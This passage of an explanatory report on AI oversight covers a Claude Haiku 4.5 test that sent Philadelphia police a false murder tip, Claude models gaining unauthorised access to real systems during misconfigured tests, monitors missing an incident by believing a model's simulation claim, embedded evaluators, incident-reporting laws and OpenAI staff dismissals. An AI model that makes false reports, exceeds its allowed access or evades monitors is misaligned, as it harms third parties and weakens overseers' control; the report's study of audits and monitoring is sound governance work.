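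No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the firm had caused the September suits by leaving mediation. That month OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the user. British Columbia also wants a court order changing how the firm handles conversations that could lead to violence.

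On December 3 the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations entirely secret. She ordered the release of most of the disputed court papers on December 8, without any weapon-making instructions, and left the two sides to negotiate over the complete logs. The conversations should help outsiders judge whether the threat looked credible in June 2025.

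## Outside auditors, incident reporting and staff warnings

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

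Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The firm acknowledged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". It had considered what the model might do to other people's websites, but its list of prohibitions was incomplete.

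The tip did little damage because the police site marked it as spam and no homicide investigator received it. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News story, reports that police staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. It found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic says in its own report that it shared the finding on October 8, as soon as it had finished a technical review. A short phone call on September 29 would not have required that review, but it would have saved only about a week.

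Anthropic ended the test and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company was also changing how it trains its models. Haiku 4.5 was already a public product, but the harm came from a test inside the firm, so a review limited to launches would have missed it.

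### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had been searching its records for more serious incidents that summer. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The models should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. The firm found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, reasoned and did.

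That scan missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, so METR's involvement helped uncover the incident before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which came to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would need some 450 years of full-time work, so the firm had little choice but to use software.

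The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, but this is limited evidence that it missed none. If a search catches each incident with probability *s*, it catches all four with probability *s*⁴, which is 5% when *s* is 0.47. A search that misses half of all incidents could therefore still have found these four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search.

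An AI reviewer can share the faults of the model it checks. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed one of the four incidents because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The search was for break-ins, so it could easily have missed a polite message to the police. Anthropic published the results on September 9, 19 days before it found the tip.

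### Who else can look

All of this was the firm checking itself. The table compares five ways to bring in someone with less to lose from bad news.

| Remedy | What it can see | Whom it reports to | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Logs, approvals and staff across the firm | The board | Nothing itself, but the board can stop a launch |
| Embedded outside assessors | Internal tools, records and staff, on agreed terms | The firm and the public, after redactions | Nothing; they can publish |
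| User-led audits | How the product behaves | The public | Nothing; they can embarrass the firm |
| Reports to a regulator | What the firm has found, if the law covers it | The state | Depends on the law, which may allow only fines |
| Staff warnings | Whatever the employee works on | Managers, the board, regulators or the press | Nothing, unless the employee has that authority |

Unlike incident reporting, outside audits and staff warnings are likely to reveal a harm while the firm can still quietly prevent it, but both depend on the firm's leaders to act.

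### Internal audit

Banks and large listed companies usually have three layers of control. Business teams manage their own risks, risk and compliance specialists set rules and check on those teams, and internal auditors, who answer to the board, check the first two layers. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that the firms building the most advanced models should have an internal audit team, partly because employees could take their concerns to it.

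An auditor could catch unauthorised prompt edits like those made to Grok without knowing anything about language models or even reading the edits. Suppose a firm made 40 changes to a chatbot's live prompt last quarter, and two of them skipped review. If an auditor picks 20 changes at random and asks for the written approval of each, the chance of picking at least one of the two is 76%.

The same method would have done less at Meta. An auditor who asked whether the right departments had approved the chatbot rulebook would have found that they had. To catch the passages about children, she would have had to compare the rulebook with Meta's published policies, or read it and object. For the false tip, an auditor could usefully have asked who may run a test on the live internet, who reads the transcripts and how soon, even without foreseeing a message to the police.

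Schuett also lists limits of audits: they slow work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and an auditor has to be able to recognise a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious of these at a young firm where the chief executive dominates the board.

### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a firm is still developing a model or using it internally. Many of these risks also depend on the firm's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time. But the false tip supports the conclusion, because no test of a finished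 model would have shown how long Anthropic took to read its own records.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. They have company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

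METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report suggests what outside reviewers can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

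If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the "low risk" verdict becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. A reader who saw only the verdict would miss this. Anthropic's managers may have understood it already, but the public had less reason to believe it before METR wrote it down.

### Are the assessors independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the firm, has too few people, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

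Embedded evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them. A bank supervisor answers to a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR, an outside evaluator, can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, although ending it after a critical report would look terrible.

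The staffing objection holds if METR's six people have to check the records by reading them. If each read 50 transcripts a day, they would get through about 75,000 a year. Even if all of those were clean, the 3/*n* rule from the section on Google's search answers would allow up to 19,000 bad transcripts among 481 million.

METR could test the search by writing 200 transcripts in which a model does something it shouldn't, mixing them with the real ones without telling the team that runs the scan, and counting how many the scan flags. If it flags 170, it catches about 85% of such cases, give or take five percentage points. That would be far more informative than finding four known incidents again. Invented transcripts may be easier to spot than real ones, so the scan would probably catch a smaller share of real cases.

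Keeping evaluators financially independent is a harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the firm or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture, a consulting firm, also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to want the public to trust the technology.

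The best evidence on paid auditors comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

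AI firms could copy most of this. They could pay into a common fund, which needs only their agreement, and a third party could assign the assessors. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations have the skills, and an assessor who moved from one firm to a competitor would take secrets with them.

It would also help with cost. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, which only the largest developers could consider. A firm with one chatbot and 50 employees can't host six assessors, but it could afford a few weeks of an auditor's time and probably doesn't need more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggests a similar range of assurance levels, from a time-limited audit up to continuous checks that would work even if the firm tried to deceive the auditor.

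Firms also object that they can't safely show outsiders everything. Anthropic says it withholds some details because they would help malicious actors, and others, such as how much computing power it uses, because they are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but they support letting an assessor read the material and publish a judgement, as METR did. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the firm's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had therefore made the firm look better, intentionally or not, and METR could report this without revealing the examples.

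EconoTimes also reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Redacted findings are hard to repeat. Assessors could at least state how many passages the firm removed and whether the removals changed the overall impression.

### Audits led by users

METR concentrates on catastrophic risks. It doesn't look for insulting photo labels or crops that leave someone out, and it would be poorly suited to finding them. Users found both problems without inside access, and entrants to Twitter's bias bounty found harms that the company's own researchers had not considered.

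*End-User Audits* (Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a more organised version, a tool that lets people without technical training examine an algorithm. The user rates a small number of online comments for toxicity. Software then predicts how that person would rate thousands more, and shows where the algorithm's ratings differ from these predictions. The user looks for patterns in the differences and writes up the ones that matter.

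Seventeen people tried it on a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. They found faults that formal audits had already reported, along with less familiar ones. The program missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that have been reclaimed by the groups they once insulted.

An ordinary test can easily miss the second fault because its answer key contains the same mistake. Suppose five people label each comment, the majority decides, and one person in ten knows that a particular slur can be friendly. The chance that at least three of the five know this is less than 1%, so the answer key marks almost every friendly use as toxic, and a program that agrees with the key gets a perfect score. Asking the people who use the word solves this problem, whereas hiring more labellers from the same population makes it worse.

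User audits are cheap and suit products that anyone can try, which excludes hiring software. They would not have caught the false tip, because no user took part in that test. The only people outside Anthropic who could have noticed the tip were the police, and their spam filter blocked it.

### What firms have to report

Anthropic chose to publish the false tip. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that studies AI oversight and later became one of OpenAI's assessors, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

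Some duties are now law:

| Rule | Does it bind? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
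| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring software | From December 2027, after a postponement | Monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| White House Accord | No | Six firms form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 |

SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incidents that a firm must report include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The law would not cover Google's photo labels, Twitter's crops, ChatGPT's flattery or Grok's sexualised pictures, and it almost certainly would not cover the false tip.

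The EU's definition is wider. A serious incident includes a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, including those against discrimination. Once the postponed rules apply, a firm that sold a biased hiring model like Amazon's in Europe would have to report it. But the rules for high-risk systems apply only to listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and to AI in certain regulated products, so they would not cover a photo app that insults its users.

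Deadlines of this kind also start too late to fix the problem in Philadelphia, because both laws count from when the firm learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, so it would have met a 15-day deadline, and the 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted. A rule that only punishes late reports can even reward a firm for not looking for incidents. To shorten the time before a firm learns of an incident, a law would also have to require monitoring, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems.

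A report published quickly may explain an incident poorly. In July, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and ignored good evidence that they were not. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A sensible rule would require a short report within days, so that those affected can protect themselves, and a full explanation later.

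The White House Accord covers more firms' internal workings than either law, but it is only a promise. ABC News reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". It applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not to Microsoft or Amazon. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, the six firms must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so in January, at least, the auditors will have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

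### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An employee may know about a harm long before an auditor arrives or a legal deadline begins. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the firm with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

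This leaves out most of the people discussed here. A software engineer who worries about sexualised pictures, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft, is not reporting a danger of 50 deaths and may not count as a safety employee. He would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what goes wrong in AI products is legal.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in an investigation of OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems. A week after the dismissals, the three wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the firm. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to the news site The Information and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

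Korbak says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Balesni says senior people supported his work with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so that monitors can check it, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

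The letter gives one side of an employment dispute. Judging by the accusations the three answer, OpenAI's case concerns how they handled confidential information. A company has to be able to enforce rules about that. Outside assessors also need it to enforce them, because no firm will open its records to outsiders if its own staff share them freely. If OpenAI has logs or messages that contradict the letter, it may not be free to publish them. The letter does not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for warning of a danger.

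The effect on other employees, however, doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. Employees who have to guess will share less, and they will probably first stop making informal remarks to outside assessors, such as that a certain log is worth reading. METR's access to Anthropic's employees is valuable mainly because of such remarks.

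The law gives little protection to employees who talk to private evaluators, since SB 53's list of people to whom an employee may safely report does not include such evaluators. Whether an OpenAI researcher can speak frankly to METR depends on OpenAI's own rules.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded assessors, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the firm would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four assessors it announced about a month later. The third request would take almost no effort to meet. A page listing what employees may show an assessor, and whom to ask when they aren't sure, would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a dismissal after the fact, and the next researcher in Korbak's position could cite it.
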